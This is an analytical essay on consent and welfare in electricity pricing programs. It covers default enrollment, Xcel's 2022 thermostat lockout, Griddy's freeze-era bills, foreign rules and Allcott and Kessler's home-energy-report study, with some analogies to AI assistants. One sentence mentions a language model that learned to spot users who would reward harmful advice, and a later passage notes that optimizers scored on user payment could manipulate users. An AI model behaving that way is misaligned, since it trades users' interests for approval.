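Defaults can cause the inattention used to justify them. In an experiment reported in *Defaults and Attention*, Caplin and Martin measured attention by how long people took to decide, and found that people offered a good default tend to "drop out", accepting it without looking. An operator could build trust with several good defaults and then introduce a bad one that few people would examine. In a laboratory market for services, Sitzia, Zheng and Zizzo (2012) found that participants stuck with defaults that left them worse off, partly through inattention and partly because the tariffs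 were complicated.

The obvious alternative to default enrollment is to make everyone choose. Experiments by Altmann and co-authors suggest that prompting people to choose makes them less passive and improves their decisions on the matter in question, but worsens their decisions on other matters.

A cheaper option is to ask only a random sample of the enrolled households. The operator could show each one what it would pay on both plans and require it to choose. If 70% picked the new plan, that would be decent evidence that the default suits most of the households that never stated a choice. If only 30% did, the operator should change the default, even if few people had complained.

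The Sacramento default looks defensible as a pricing policy because SMUD told customers about it, they could leave for free, and most bills would have changed by less than $10 a month. These are reasons to permit enrollment without consent, but they don't show that the 76% consented. They also wouldn't justify a plan that could cost customers more or was harder to leave.

### Exit rates when whole cities switch

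SMUD moved nearly all its residential customers to time-of-day prices in 2018 and 2019. In 2019 the summer price was 28 cents per kilowatt-hour from 5 to 8 p.m. on weekdays and 12 cents from midnight to noon. *SMUD's Time-of-Day Rate* (Hernandez and McCord, 2025) reports that 98% of customers were on the plan in 2019 and 2020, and 97% in 2021 and in early 2025. So 2 to 3% had chosen the alternative, a fixed rate.

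This is far fewer than left during the experiment, when 7.4% of the time-of-use default group were off the plan after two summers. The utility had promoted the new prices heavily, and 90% of customers knew about them by March 2019, so ignorance of the change can't explain why most customers stayed. But leaving now cost money, because the fixed rate is about 4% higher than the standard one, or $4.80 a month for a household with a $120 bill. A customer whose bill rose by 3% under the new prices would pay even more after leaving. SMUD's reason for the surcharge is that the fixed rate attracts people who use a lot of power in the evening and cost more to serve. The surcharge is fair, but it means the exit rate measures only how many people disliked the plan enough to pay to avoid it.

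SMUD estimates that the change cut residential peak demand by about 8% in 2019 and by 4 to 7% in 2021. These estimates are less reliable than the experiment's because nearly everyone was on the new prices, so there was no control group.

The American Public Power Association's *Moving Ahead with Time of Use Rates* says that enrollment under default plans often exceeds 98%, while a plan that people have to sign up for is considered a success if 10% enroll. California's large investor-owned utilities made time-of-use prices the default after pilots that tested for hardship. KPBS reported that San Diego's utility was the first to move nearly all its customers to these prices.

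Fort Collins, Colorado, switched its 67,500 residential customers to time-of-day rates in October 2018. The American Public Power Association does not report what share of customers left the new rates. It describes one time-of-day rate for homes with gas heating and another for all-electric homes, but no flat rate that customers could move to. After a year, 65% of accounts had lower annual bills than under the old rates. Peak use was 7.5% lower than the year before, but this comparison again had no control group.

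Customers had no alternative to the new prices, so there is no exit rate to show how many objected. The closest measure is the calls and emails the utility received, which came from about 2% of customers. That is close to the share who left in Sacramento, but it includes customers with ordinary questions as well as complaints. The utility received several angry emails before the change and friendlier ones once bills turned out not to have risen much. In the records, a customer who hated the new prices but didn't call or write looks the same as one who liked them.

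## Checking that consent covers what the system later does

Fort Collins moved its customers to new prices without asking them, so no one could later claim they had agreed. When people join a program themselves, the company has a record of their agreement, usually a ticked box, and relies on it for years. But that agreement may not cover everything the company later does. In Colorado, a utility locked the thermostats of thousands of households during a heat wave and pointed out that they had joined voluntarily. In Texas, families who had chosen to pay wholesale electricity prices got bills for thousands of dollars.

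### Four checks on a ticked box

Consent covers an action if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Did the person know that the system could take such an action?
2. Did they understand the worst case, in degrees, hours or dollars?
3. Could they refuse when the action came?
4. Did the operator ask again when the terms changed?

The question about refusal needs an exception, because people sometimes have good reason to give up the right to refuse. Someone who gives a friend their car keys before a party wants the friend to keep them at midnight, even if they ask for them back. An emergency program is also more useful to the grid if its members can't drop out during an emergency. So a lockout can be consistent with consent, but only if people knowingly agreed to it. Because a lockout prevents people who misunderstood the offer from objecting on the day, the operator has to be much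 surer that they understood it when they joined.

A change in what software can do should count as a change in the terms. Suppose an energy assistant can only recommend tariffs, and then an update lets it sign contracts. Its users agreed only to receive advice, even if the wording of the agreement hasn't changed.

An operator can answer the first two questions cheaply by asking a random sample of members, a month after they join, how hot their home could get and whether they could always stop it. The operator should ask before anything goes wrong, because afterwards people who suffered have a reason to say they never knew.

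### The Colorado lockout

On Tuesday, August 30, 2022, temperatures around Denver reached the 90s Fahrenheit, and a power plant unit in Pueblo went offline. The utility, Xcel Energy, responded by locking the thermostats in AC Rewards, a program that pays households to let it adjust their air conditioning. In Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, one man describes a thermostat stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Some customers said their homes reached 88°F (31°C), according to KNSI (2022).

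9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time* reports that the program had 22,190 participants among Xcel's 1.5 million Colorado customers. The widely quoted figure of 22,000 customers locked out therefore seems to be the program's whole enrollment, which would include people who were away or who were comfortable and never tried to change their thermostat. In surveys after three events in 2020, about 20% of participants said they had opted out. If the same share tried in 2022, about 4,400 households would have found that they couldn't.

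Participants got $100 for joining and $25 a year. Xcel assured them on its website that they could opt out of events "at any time", but also warned that system emergencies might occasionally cause an event "that cannot be overridden" (both quoted in Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan utilities say their customers will control their own thermostats*). So Xcel had disclosed the possibility of a lockout, but next to a sentence that contradicted it.

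The full terms for the Minnesota version of the program, which Xcel Energy gave to South Dakota's regulator in 2019, are more precise. They distinguish "Voluntary Events", which customers can leave at any time, from "Mandatory Events", which they can't. Xcel could call a mandatory event only during a formal grid alert, declared when a utility can no longer meet its customers' expected needs, and would notify customers by email. But the terms didn't limit how long a mandatory event could last or how far it could raise the temperature. If Colorado's terms were similar, a customer who read them in full would have known that a lockout was possible but not how severe it could be.

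Few people who joined Xcel's Colorado program had a clear picture of it. *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022), from Xcel's subsidiary Public Service Company of Colorado, includes findings from the consultancy Guidehouse's evaluation of the 2020 season. Guidehouse surveyed about 50 people who had just joined, and only 10% expected events at the hours stated on the website, 3 to 7 p.m. on weekdays. The website's hours were also wrong, since Xcel called events of four or six hours between 2 and 8 p.m. More than half of those surveyed expected an adjustment of 2 or 3 degrees, but the actual adjustment was 4.

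Guidehouse also asked participants whether there had been an event that day. After real events, 44% said yes, but 16% also said yes on a day without one, so only about a third really knew that an event had happened.

The program was still popular. About 90% of participants said they were likely to stay, and 87% of new members were satisfied with how they had enrolled. An easier sign-up process had more than doubled enrollment in three months. Satisfaction and ease of joining are poor evidence of informed consent, because people can be happy with a program they misunderstand as long as nothing reveals the misunderstanding.

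Past events had probably misled people too, because participants had been able to override every one for six years. Tony Talarico, the man with the locked thermostat, told Denver7 that he could normally override such messages and had no idea a lockout was possible. His experience had given him good reason to think he could always override them. Users of an AI assistant also learn what it can do mostly from what it has done, so the first use of a rare power will surprise them even if the terms have always mentioned it.

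Xcel had also changed how it told people about events. Before 2020 it emailed participants in advance, but it then left this to the thermostat makers' apps. Its website still listed email as an option, and 40% of the new members surveyed expected to get an email. In April 2022, four months before the lockout, the company responded to Guidehouse's findings by promising better communication about events.

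Some complaints involved consent that was years old or may never have been given. In a follow-up report by Denver7, Lisa Bledsoe of Greeley said she paid $99 for a repair visit because her house had reached 80°F and she thought her air conditioner was broken. She wasn't in AC Rewards, but ten years earlier she had joined Saver's Switch, another Xcel program that turns air conditioners off and on. Another customer, Thomas Nunley, said he had never signed up for AC Rewards or received any payment. Xcel said everyone in these programs had joined voluntarily. A relative or previous resident could have enrolled a thermostat like his, but then the consent on record would be someone else's.

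The Minnesota terms would have let such consent go further out of date. Xcel promised 30 days' notice by email if it changed the payments. To learn of any other change, customers had to check the website or phone the company.

### What Xcel changed, and a later story

Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, defended the lockout. He said it was a short period of discomfort that helped everyone, and that people had chosen the program for the incentives. When Denver7 asked whether the company would notify people better, he called it "a terrific point" and said Xcel was always looking for ways to improve communication. He also warned that hot weather might bring more events.

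Participation kept growing. Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022), published ten weeks after the lockout, reports over 6,300 new participants in the first nine months of the year. Its paragraph on the program doesn't mention the lockout. The payments also seem unchanged, since the enrollment page on Greater Grid lists $100 for joining and $25 a year in Colorado. If the lockout made membership less attractive, Xcel has not had to raise the payments to attract members.

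In August 2026, news sites published a similar story about a different customer. According to 96.9 the Dog Rocks!'s *Woman Blocked From Lowering Temperature By Thermostat Due To Grid Stress* (2026), Kyri Baker wanted to cool her home to 75°F so that her daughter could fall asleep, but couldn't set the thermostat below 79°F. That article attributes the lock to Saver's Switch, while KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?* (2026) attributes it to AC Rewards. AC Rewards fits the story better because it works through the thermostat.

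The iHeart station's account gives no date for the incident. It describes an appeal to save power from 3 to 10 p.m. that closely matches one Xcel Energy (2025) issued on August 7, 2025, so parts of the story may be a year old. The account is reasonable evidence that a customer found their thermostat locked some time after 2022, but not that there was a second mass lockout.

### Wholesale prices in a Texas freeze

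Griddy, a Texas electricity retailer, charged households the wholesale price of power plus $9.99 a month. In most months this was a good deal for people who could avoid using power during expensive hours. In February 2021 a severe winter storm knocked out power plants while demand for heating rose sharply, and the state's grid operators raised the wholesale price to $9,000 per megawatt-hour, according to CBS News' *Griddy Energy settles with Texas, releasing customers from $9,000 power bills*.

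That is $9 per kilowatt-hour. A 1.5-kilowatt space heater running all day uses 36 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $4 at an ordinary price of 12 cents and $324 at $9. KTRK's *Texas energy provider sued over electric bills during winter storm* (2021) describes one customer who usually paid $200 to $250 for electricity and was charged about $9,000. According to the Texas Attorney General, about 24,000 former customers still owed $29.1 million in March, or about $1,200 each. That doesn't include what Griddy had already taken from customers' accounts.

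Griddy's customers knew that their price would vary, because that was the point of the product, but they are less likely to have understood the worst case. The state publicly capped the wholesale price at $9,000 per megawatt-hour, but to see what that meant for their bill, customers had to know about the cap, convert it to kilowatt-hours and imagine paying it for days. The state accused Griddy of promising prices consistently below those of traditional companies, according to State AG Report's *Energy Company Releases Customers from Astronomical Energy Bills*. A customer who believed that promise would have had no reason to work out the worst case.

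Griddy's customers had only a limited ability to refuse. The company urged them to switch to another provider as prices rose, but many couldn't find one that would take them in time. They could also turn off the heating, but that is hardly an acceptable choice in a freeze. The contract hadn't changed, so there was no formal reason to ask for their consent again, but people who agree to pay a market price may not expect officials to set it at the maximum.

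| | Colorado lockout | Griddy |
|---|---|---|
| Knew it could happen | Many probably didn't | Yes, that prices would vary |
| Understood the worst case | Unlikely | Probably few |
| Could refuse when it came | No | Only with difficulty |
| Asked again after changes | No sign of it | The contract stayed the same |

Texas sued Griddy for deceptive trade practices, and the company filed for bankruptcy in March 2021. The case settled on August 30 of that year, according to Click2Houston (2021). The settlement released customers from unpaid charges for February 15 to 19, and those who had already paid could file claims in the bankruptcy. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the advertising was deceptive, or whether properly informed customers would have had to pay.

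House Bill 16, which Texas passed in 2021, prohibits companies from selling plans of this kind to households and small businesses. Larger customers can still buy them, but must first sign a statement that their bill may be several times higher in a month with high wholesale prices and that they are responsible for paying it. In effect, Texas decided that a clear warning is enough to let a larger customer take on this risk, but not a household or small business.

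The ban took the choice away from some households that understood the risk and could have managed it, for example with a battery. A limit on the monthly bill would have protected customers and left them the choice, though a retailer would have to charge for it.

Active consent can matter less than the size of the possible loss. In the Sacramento experiment, many households never chose their critical-peak prices, but a typical home that ignored all 12 event days would have paid only about $50 extra over the summer. Griddy's customers had all chosen their plan, and some of them were charged thousands of dollars over a few days. An operator that isn't sure people understand the worst case can limit how much they could lose.

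### Rules in Australia, Britain and Germany

Some Australian retailers moved households to time-of-use prices without asking, after installing smart meters, which record hourly use. In November 2024 the Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the national energy rules, decided that retailers need the household's explicit informed consent to change its tariff structure in the two years after it gets a smart meter. The retailer has to explain everything relevant in plain language, and the customer has to say yes.

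This safeguard accompanies a meter rollout that began in December 2025 and is due to reach nearly every home by 2030, so in late 2026 many households are still within their two years or don't yet have a meter. The rule doesn't cover Victoria, which has its own system, or stop a retailer from raising prices within the existing structure. A customer on a flat rate may therefore still pay more without having agreed to it. A retailer can also wait until the two years are over and then count on customers not to act.

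Britain plans to license the companies that control household devices. The Energy Act 2023 gave ministers the power to require licenses, which Ofgem, the energy regulator, would issue and enforce. This system is the least settled of the three. The government's 2025 plans pointed to a start in about 2027, so in late 2026 the power would exist in law but no license would be in operation. A license can address problems that a customer's agreement can't, such as weak cybersecurity or a company that never answers complaints. It can also require companies to explain the worst case before customers sign.

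Britain already protects the right to refuse for one kind of device. Under regulations that took effect in 2022, a new home car charger must come with a default schedule that avoids peak hours, and the owner must be able to change this schedule at first use. The owner must also be able to override the schedule, or a company's control of the charger, whenever the car has to be ready sooner. A charger maker couldn't include a feature that blocks overrides, as some American thermostats do.

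Germany requires some devices to be controllable without asking for the owner's consent to the control. Anyone who has installed a heat pump, private car charger, air conditioner or battery that draws more than 4.2 kilowatts since January 2024 must let the local network operator reduce its power when the local grid is overloaded. The operator can't turn the device off completely and normally has to leave it at least 4.2 kilowatts. It also can't limit the rest of the household's electricity. In return, the household's network fees are reduced, usually by about €110 to €190 a year under the standard option. The operator also can't refuse or delay connecting the device on the grounds that the local grid is too weak.

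Suppose an operator reduces an 11-kilowatt charger to 4.2 kilowatts for two hours. The car takes in 8.4 kilowatt-hours instead of 22, which is still enough to drive nearly 50 kilometers. After the restriction ends, the charger needs about an hour and a quarter at full power to make up the difference, so the owner of a car parked overnight may never notice.

The rules remain in effect in late 2026, though some parts are transitional. Operators that can't yet measure overloads as they happen may reduce power as a precaution for up to two hours a day, until the end of 2028 at the latest. Older devices whose owners never agreed to any control are permanently exempt. Germany has therefore avoided the problem that Australia's consent rule tries to solve, which is changing the terms for people who have already bought a device.

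### Is open compulsion better than consent on paper?

Everyone in the Colorado program had, at least officially, signed up, so it looks freer than the German one. But people who didn't know about lockouts had consented in name only. Arguably, the German household gets fairer treatment, even though nobody asked for its consent.

A German household can find out in advance how far the operator may reduce its power. The same limit applies to its neighbors, and the household gets the discount even if the operator never makes a reduction. Public officials made the rule and have to defend it in public and in court. In Colorado, a household that had missed one sentence on a website got no such limit, and when it complained, the company replied that the household had volunteered. If people didn't understand what they were agreeing to, the lockout was also compulsory, and they were subject to it because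 they hadn't read closely. Nominal consent can even make their position worse, by shifting the blame from the company to the customer.

The Colorado arrangement can be defended because even a poorly informed choice leaves people with options. Nearly 99% of Xcel's customers in the state were not in the program, and members who hated the lockout could leave afterwards, whereas a German family that wants a heat pump of ordinary size can't avoid the rule. The German discount also doesn't depend on how much a reduction hurts. €150 a year is generous for someone whose car is parked from six in the evening until eight the next morning, but it may be too little for a nurse who gets home at seven and has to drive 100 kilometers at ten. Because a voluntary program has to keep its members, its operator has some reason to care whether they are uncomfortable that the operator of a compulsory program doesn't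 have.

Paying people doesn't by itself make compulsion legitimate, just as paying for something you took without permission doesn't make the taking legitimate. Germany's rule has to rest on public authority and a good reason for overriding individual refusals. The reason is fairly good, because households on a street share the same cables and transformer, and everyone may lose power if a few refuse to reduce their use. With a tight limit on what the operator can do, the burden seems too small to require each household's permission.

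 Open compulsion on those terms is better than nominal consent, though not better than consent that passes all four checks.

A private company can't use this argument. If an AI company locks its users' settings and pays them for it, no legislature or regulator has decided that the burden is fair. The company still relies on a contract, so its users have to know about the lock, understand the worst case and agree to give up the right to refuse.

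Xcel could find out whether its customers accept lockouts by offering them separately. Everyone would get $25 a year for events they can always override, and those who also accept emergency lockouts, up to a stated temperature and number of hours, would get more. If 60% of the 22,190 participants agreed for an extra $20, the company would have about 13,300 homes whose thermostats it could lock in an emergency, with much less doubt about their consent. If hardly anyone agreed for less than $100, most of the households locked out in 2022 probably never meant to sell their right to override for $25.

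## Asking whether people are better off by their own judgment

Researchers have used priced choices, like the one suggested for Xcel's customers, to find out whether a program leaves people better off. Energy savings alone can't show this. A family that cuts $5 from its gas bill by keeping the house colder gains less than $5, because it gives up some warmth. It may also have spent an evening sealing windows, or felt guilty each time a letter came. If the cold and the guilt bother the family enough, it is worse off even with the lower bill.

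Utilities usually evaluate a program by comparing the value of the energy saved with the cost of running the program, a method regulators call the program administrator cost test. This comparison leaves out whether people are better off by their own judgment. Applied to a program that helps people quit smoking, it would count the money they no longer spend on cigarettes but not the enjoyment they gave up or the effort of quitting.

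### Seven choices about four letters

In *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, Allcott and Kessler (2019) measured what home energy reports were worth to the people who received them. They worked with Opower and Central Hudson Gas and Electric, a utility in upstate New York. Opower randomly chose half of 19,929 gas customers to receive up to four reports between October 2014 and April 2015.

The last report came with a survey about the following winter. It asked seven questions, each a choice between two options. One offered four more reports plus a $9 check, or a $10 check and no reports. Anyone who took the reports gave up $1 for them, and so valued them at $1 or more. Other questions worked in the opposite direction, such as four more reports plus a $10 check, or a $9 check and no reports. Taking the $9 meant giving up $1 to stop the letters. The survey could therefore record a negative willingness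 to pay. (Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to receive something, and it is negative if they would pay to avoid it.)

A lottery picked one of the seven questions for each respondent, and the utility sent whatever that person had chosen, which gave people a reason to answer truthfully. But the odds were very uneven, according to Allcott and Kessler's 2016 draft. About 98.6% of the time, the lottery picked the question that offered a choice between reports plus $10 and a $1 check. It favored this question because the utility had to keep most households in the program to satisfy its regulator, and 94% of respondents chose the reports on it. The survey didn't mention the odds, but people who knew them would have had little reason to think hard about the other six questions.

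About a quarter of the recipients answered by mail or phone. On average they would pay $2.80 for a second year of reports, according to *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials. One in five would pay at least $9, while 34% would rather get no reports, even for free.

By September 2015, only 16 of the 9,964 recipients (0.16%) had canceled. An operator who used the cancellation rate to estimate how many people would rather not get the reports would have been too low by a factor of about 200, since 34% of survey respondents felt that way. Part of the gap is easy to explain, because more than half of that 34% were within a dollar of indifference, and hardly anyone makes a phone call to avoid a 40-cent nuisance. But about 6% of respondents would have given up at least $9 to avoid the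 reports. If respondents were typical of recipients, that is around 600 households, nearly all of which had never canceled. Some respondents may have misread the questions or chosen the smaller check as a protest. Still, all six households that had canceled and also answered the survey gave a negative value, which suggests that at least some of the negative answers were sincere.

### The formula, worked for one household

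Allcott and Kessler put these answers into a formula for the change in social welfare, which counts the household, the utility and everyone affected by pollution:

change in welfare = ΔV − C + (π − φ) × Δe

- ΔV is what the reports are worth to the household, measured by its willingness to pay. It covers the lower bill, the effort, the lost comfort and any guilt or pride.
- C is the cost of running the program, per household.
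- Δe is the change in gas use, which is negative when use falls.
- π is the utility's markup, the difference between what it charges for a unit of gas and what it pays for it.
- φ is the environmental damage from a unit of gas.

The markup pays for pipes, meter reading and other fixed costs. When a household uses less gas, the utility collects less toward these costs and eventually raises prices to make up the difference.

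In the second winter, the reports cut the average household's gas use by 6.59 hundred cubic feet and its bill by $4.91, according to the published appendix to Allcott and Kessler, *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*. Per household, the utility lost $2.53 in revenue net of the cost of the gas, and the program cost $2.22 to run. The 2016 draft puts the environmental damage at 41 cents per hundred cubic feet, so the avoided damage was worth $2.71. The last column applies the same figures to an invented household that would pay $3 to avoid the reports.

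| Dollars per household | Standard accounting | Average household | Household that dislikes the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the household | 4.91 | 2.80 | −3.00 |
| Cost of running the program | −2.22 | −2.22 | −2.22 |
| Utility's lost revenue | −2.53 | −2.53 | −2.53 |
| Environmental damage avoided | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Change in welfare | 2.87 | 0.76 | −5.04 |

The published gain is $0.77, and the one-cent difference from the figure here is probably due to rounding. Standard accounting counts the whole bill saving as a benefit and so overstates the gain almost fourfold. The difference of about $2.10 is the value of the money, time and comfort the household gave up to save $4.91, plus the unpleasant feelings it experienced. Standard accounting would still record a gain of $2.87 for the household that dislikes the reports, because it counts only the change in gas use.

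The draft also found that 34% preferred no reports, but it put the gain at $0.49 and the overstatement at a factor of six. Most of the change came from a better estimate of the utility's lost revenue, which fell from $2.80 to $2.53. A 27-cent revision could change the factor this much because the factor is calculated by dividing by the gain, which is small. The hidden cost changed proportionally less than the factor, from $2.42 in the draft to about $2.10 in the final version.

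Whether the program helps at all is less certain than the size of the hidden cost. Three-quarters of recipients never answered, so Allcott and Kessler estimated how much they valued the reports from the answers of similar households. If everyone who didn't answer was indifferent to the reports, the draft's gain of $0.49 becomes a loss of $1.73. In the draft, they call that assumption unrealistically pessimistic, and people who answered only after several phone calls valued the reports about as much as those who answered the first call.

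Allcott and Kessler calculate that standard accounting may have overstated the total gain from all home energy report programs up to January 2017 by $620 million, assuming the same share of hidden costs in every program. They call this estimate speculative, since it applies a ratio from the second year of one gas program to several years of mostly different programs.

### What guilt costs

The hidden cost includes feelings, and Allcott and Kessler build them into their model of the household. Besides the price of gas, p, the household feels a "moral price", μ, for each unit it burns. It uses gas until the benefit it sees in one more unit equals the two together:

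benefit of one more unit = p + μ

A letter that makes people feel guilty about their gas use raises μ, and use falls just as it would if the price rose. The household is also worse off, as it would be after a price rise, but nobody receives any money. Suppose a household burns 500 units in a winter, and a price increase of 2 cents a unit would lead it to burn 495. The household would then pay $9.90 more for those 495 units, which the utility or the government could spend. If guilt produces the same cut, the household feels $9.90 worse off and no one gains that amount. A letter that only corrects a mistake, such as by telling people that their thermostat schedule is heating an empty house, can cut use by the same amount and leave them better off.

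*Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?*, a 2026 study of thermostat data, treats emergency appeals similarly. In its model, a request to conserve adds a psychological burden to the ordinary cost of heating, and a recommended thermostat setting gives people a target to measure themselves against.

In the phone survey, 63% of the New York households said the reports made them feel neither proud nor guilty, and 57% said they felt neither inspired nor pressured. Among the rest, good feelings were more common than bad ones. Heavy users were more likely to feel guilty or pressured, as the model predicts, because guilt rises with every unit of energy a household still uses. They still valued the reports slightly more than light users did, probably because they expected to save more.

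Allcott and Kessler were surprised to find that people who felt guilty would pay about $1.39 more for the reports than people who didn't. The difference shrank to 66 cents, too little to distinguish from chance, once they controlled for expected savings and other feelings. So people seem to have put up with guilt when they thought it helped them save. With the same controls, people who felt pressured valued the reports about $1.20 less. An evaluator who finds that a message causes guilt has found a drawback, but still has to ask whether the person thinks the message is worth it.

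Answers from the 39% who said more reports wouldn't help them save any gas covered all eight ranges, from paying at least $9 for the reports to paying at least $9 to avoid them. If these people cared only about their bills, they should have been indifferent, so the spread is further evidence that more than money was involved.

### Choosing whom to send reports to

Because households value the letters so differently, a utility could do better by sending them only to those that benefit. The simplest way is to charge what the letters cost society and let people sign up. According to the draft, the total gain would be 12 times as large if everyone who valued the letters above that price signed up. But when a utility in Ohio heavily marketed free reports to 250,000 customers, only 1.5% signed up. At that rate, the gain would be about the same as from sending the letters to everyone in the program,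 even if those who signed up were the ones who valued them most.

Allcott and Kessler's alternative is an algorithm that predicts who benefits. Their published appendix describes how they trained it:

1. Split the households into five groups.
2. For each group, use data from the other four to predict every household's willingness to pay from characteristics such as gas use, income, age and whether it rents. A second model predicts how much gas the household would save.
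3. Put both predictions into the welfare formula and send reports to the households with the largest expected gain.

Predicting each group from the other four keeps the algorithm from seeming to perform well only because it has memorized its data. Recipients can still cancel.

The published paper estimates that targeting households by their predicted willingness to pay would double the welfare gain. The predictions are rather poor, with a typical error of more than $7. The half of households with the higher predicted values would pay $3.32 on average, only about 50 cents more than the average for all households. But that difference is large relative to the 77-cent gain without targeting.

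The score used to choose recipients also matters. In the draft, which used a simpler algorithm, choosing the households that would save the most gas raised the gain per recipient from $0.49 to $0.78, while choosing by the full welfare formula raised it to $1.26. Scoring on gas alone helped because the people who saved most also tended to like the reports more. The draft calls this correlation accidental, and an operator can't count on it elsewhere. The language model that learned to recognize users who would reward harmful advice made the same kind of prediction, but with a worse score.

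### Moving the wrong people

A program can reduce welfare even if people use too much on average and the program makes them use less. *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a health warning on sugary drinks. Some people drink too much because they pay no attention to their health, and they ignore the warning for the same reason. Others already watch their health and drink the amount that suits them. They take the warning seriously and give up drinks they would have enjoyed, so average consumption falls without making anyone better off.

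To test how much this matters, Allcott and colleagues ran two online experiments, one with fuel economy labels on cars and one with health labels on drinks. They measured how much more each person would pay for one option than the other, first without a label and then with one. A control group answered twice without a label, which showed how much answers change even when no label is added.

The labels reduced demand for fuel-hungry cars and sugary drinks, but their effects varied widely between people. The drinks labels had the largest effect on the people who needed them least. Graphic warnings cut demand for sugary drinks more than enlarged nutrition facts did, yet were worse for welfare. Allcott and colleagues estimate that both the car labels and the drinks labels do harm when a well-chosen tax already holds total consumption at the right level, because a label can then help only by changing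 the right people's choices. By the same logic, where a peak price already reflects the cost of power at that hour, adding an appeal helps only if it reaches the households that misjudge their use.

These calculations need a measure of each person's mistakes, whereas Allcott and Kessler take willingness to pay at face value. In the car experiment, the researchers used earlier survey answers to work out what fuel economy was worth to each participant, and treated any difference between that value and what the participant would pay as a mistake. For drinks, they had to assume how much more people drink because of poor nutrition knowledge and weak self-control. An operator can more plausibly claim to follow people's own judgment when it corrects their arithmetic than when it corrects for weak self-control. The car choices were also hypothetical, and Allcott and colleagues doubt that their exact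 figures apply outside the experiments.

### Letting some people choose

An algorithm can use data on a household's income and gas use, but those data don't show whether its members are always cold. The household knows this but may not bother to answer. *Choosing Who Chooses* (Ida, Ishihara and colleagues, 2022) combines the two sources of information by using data from an experiment to sort people into those who should get a program, those who shouldn't, and those who should decide for themselves.

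Asking households to sign up isn't always better than enrolling everyone. Suppose half the households would each gain $10 from a program, the other half would each lose $6, and the utility can't tell from its records which are which. Enrolling everyone produces an average gain of $2. If each household makes the right choice for itself, the average rises to $5. But if only a tenth of those who would gain sign up, and none of the others do, it falls to 50 cents. Even if no household that would lose signs up, asking beats enrolling everyone only when more than 40% of those who would gain sign up. In a group where nearly everyone would gain, even a fairly high sign-up rate may not be enough.

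People's choices can also harm others. A household may join a rebate program and be paid for reductions it would have made anyway, leaving other customers to fund a rebate that saves no energy. Ida and colleagues used a randomized trial of a residential energy rebate to identify whose choices raise social welfare and whose lower it. Their method assigns some households to the rebate, excludes others, and lets the rest choose. It did better than conventional targeting, which relies on recorded characteristics alone.

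Under this method, people get to choose only where choosing raises welfare. Someone who thinks people have a right to decide about their own thermostat would object even if the algorithm were correct. The objection is weaker for a letter or a rebate than for control of a home's temperature, and an operator can partly meet it by using the algorithm only to set each person's default and letting everyone opt out.

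### Did a year of letters create the value?

All the willingness-to-pay figures from New York come from people who had already received reports for a winter. Allcott and Kessler chose experienced recipients because they know what they are being offered. But a winter of being compared with their neighbors may also have changed how much these people care about such comparisons, in which case the reports helped produce the approval that the researchers used to judge them.

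On the published figures, the second year is worth its cost only if the average household values it at about $2.03 or more (the measured $2.80 minus the net gain of $0.77). The objection would overturn the result if the first year had raised people's valuation by more than 77 cents, and it would not take much to shift valuations by that amount. A random third of households got a survey with one extra sentence reminding them that the reports compare their energy use with their neighbors'. Those households would pay 69 cents less than the others. The difference is of borderline statistical significance, but if it is real, one sentence is enough to remove most of the gain.

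The letters may also have misled people about how much they save. In the phone survey, both the average and the typical respondent overestimated the savings. People were willing to pay about 11 cents more for each extra dollar they expected to save, so if the expectation caused the difference, overestimating by $7 would account for the whole 77 cents. A sample letter in the draft advertises savings of "up to" $65 a year from programming a thermostat, while the letters saved the average household about $5 in a winter. People may therefore have judged the letters' value using savings figures from the letters themselves. Allcott and Kessler agree that such beliefs could inflate willingness to pay, but they treat the survey answers cautiously because respondents weren't paid to guess accurately.

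People whose first report contained an unwelcome surprise valued the next ones no less than anyone else did. This is reassuring, because people who would rather not know how much gas they use might undervalue the reports. The first year of reports could also have bored people and lowered their valuation, in which case the true gain is larger than estimated. The experiment can't show whether that year raised or lowered valuations, because the survey went only to households that had received reports.

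An operator could test this by also asking households, before their first report arrives, what they would pay for a year of reports. Suppose new households see a sample report, learn the true average saving, and say $1.50. After a year of reports, they say $2.80. A control group that received no reports says $1.50 at first and $1.70 a year later, so the reports themselves added $1.10. If the reports are valued at the $1.70 that households would have offered without receiving them, the program loses about 33 cents per household.

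The $1.10 difference could still be innocent if the tips were more useful than the sample suggested. To check, the operator can ask recipients what they learned, tell a random half of the control group, and ask that half for a dollar figure again. If their answer rises to about $2.80, the difference comes mostly from what recipients learned during the year. If it stays at $1.70, the letters probably changed what people want, and the operator has to decide whether their earlier or later preferences count when the two disagree.

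Programs that adapt to each household over several rounds make it harder to tell whether people are better off by their own judgment. In *Dynamic Targeting*, Ida, Ishihara and colleagues find that planning a series of energy rebates together can produce more welfare than planning each one separately, partly because people learn and form habits. An optimizer that plans this way and is scored on what people will later pay for it has an incentive to influence them so that they find it hard to give up. An AI company can avoid this by using what people will pay only to audit the system, not to train it.

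## Auditing who bears the cost

A program can leave the average household better off and still hurt households with little money. Willingness to pay is a poor measure of that harm, because a family with $20 left at the end of the month can't offer much to avoid a hot room. An audit has to look at such families separately and find out how much of their loss the program imposed and how much loss they avoided by changing what they do.

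### Two parts of a bill change

A new price changes a household's bill in two ways. It changes what the household pays for the electricity it was already using, which evaluators call the structural effect. The household may then change its habits, which adds a behavioral effect.

Two hypothetical couples each use 600 kilowatt-hours in a summer month and pay a flat 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. Their utility then switches to charging 45 cents from 2 to 8 p.m. and 20 cents at other times. A household that uses a fifth of its electricity during the peak hours would pay the same as before. One couple is retired, stays home all afternoon, and uses 210 kilowatt-hours during the peak, while the other is out at work and uses 90.

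| Invented figures, per month | Retired couple | Couple who are out |
|---|---|---|
| Old price, old habits | $150.00 | $150.00 |
| New price, old habits | $172.50 | $142.50 |
| New price, new habits | $163.00 | $140.00 |
| Structural effect | +$22.50 | −$7.50 |
| Behavioral effect | −$9.50 | −$2.50 |
| Total change | +$13.00 | −$10.00 |

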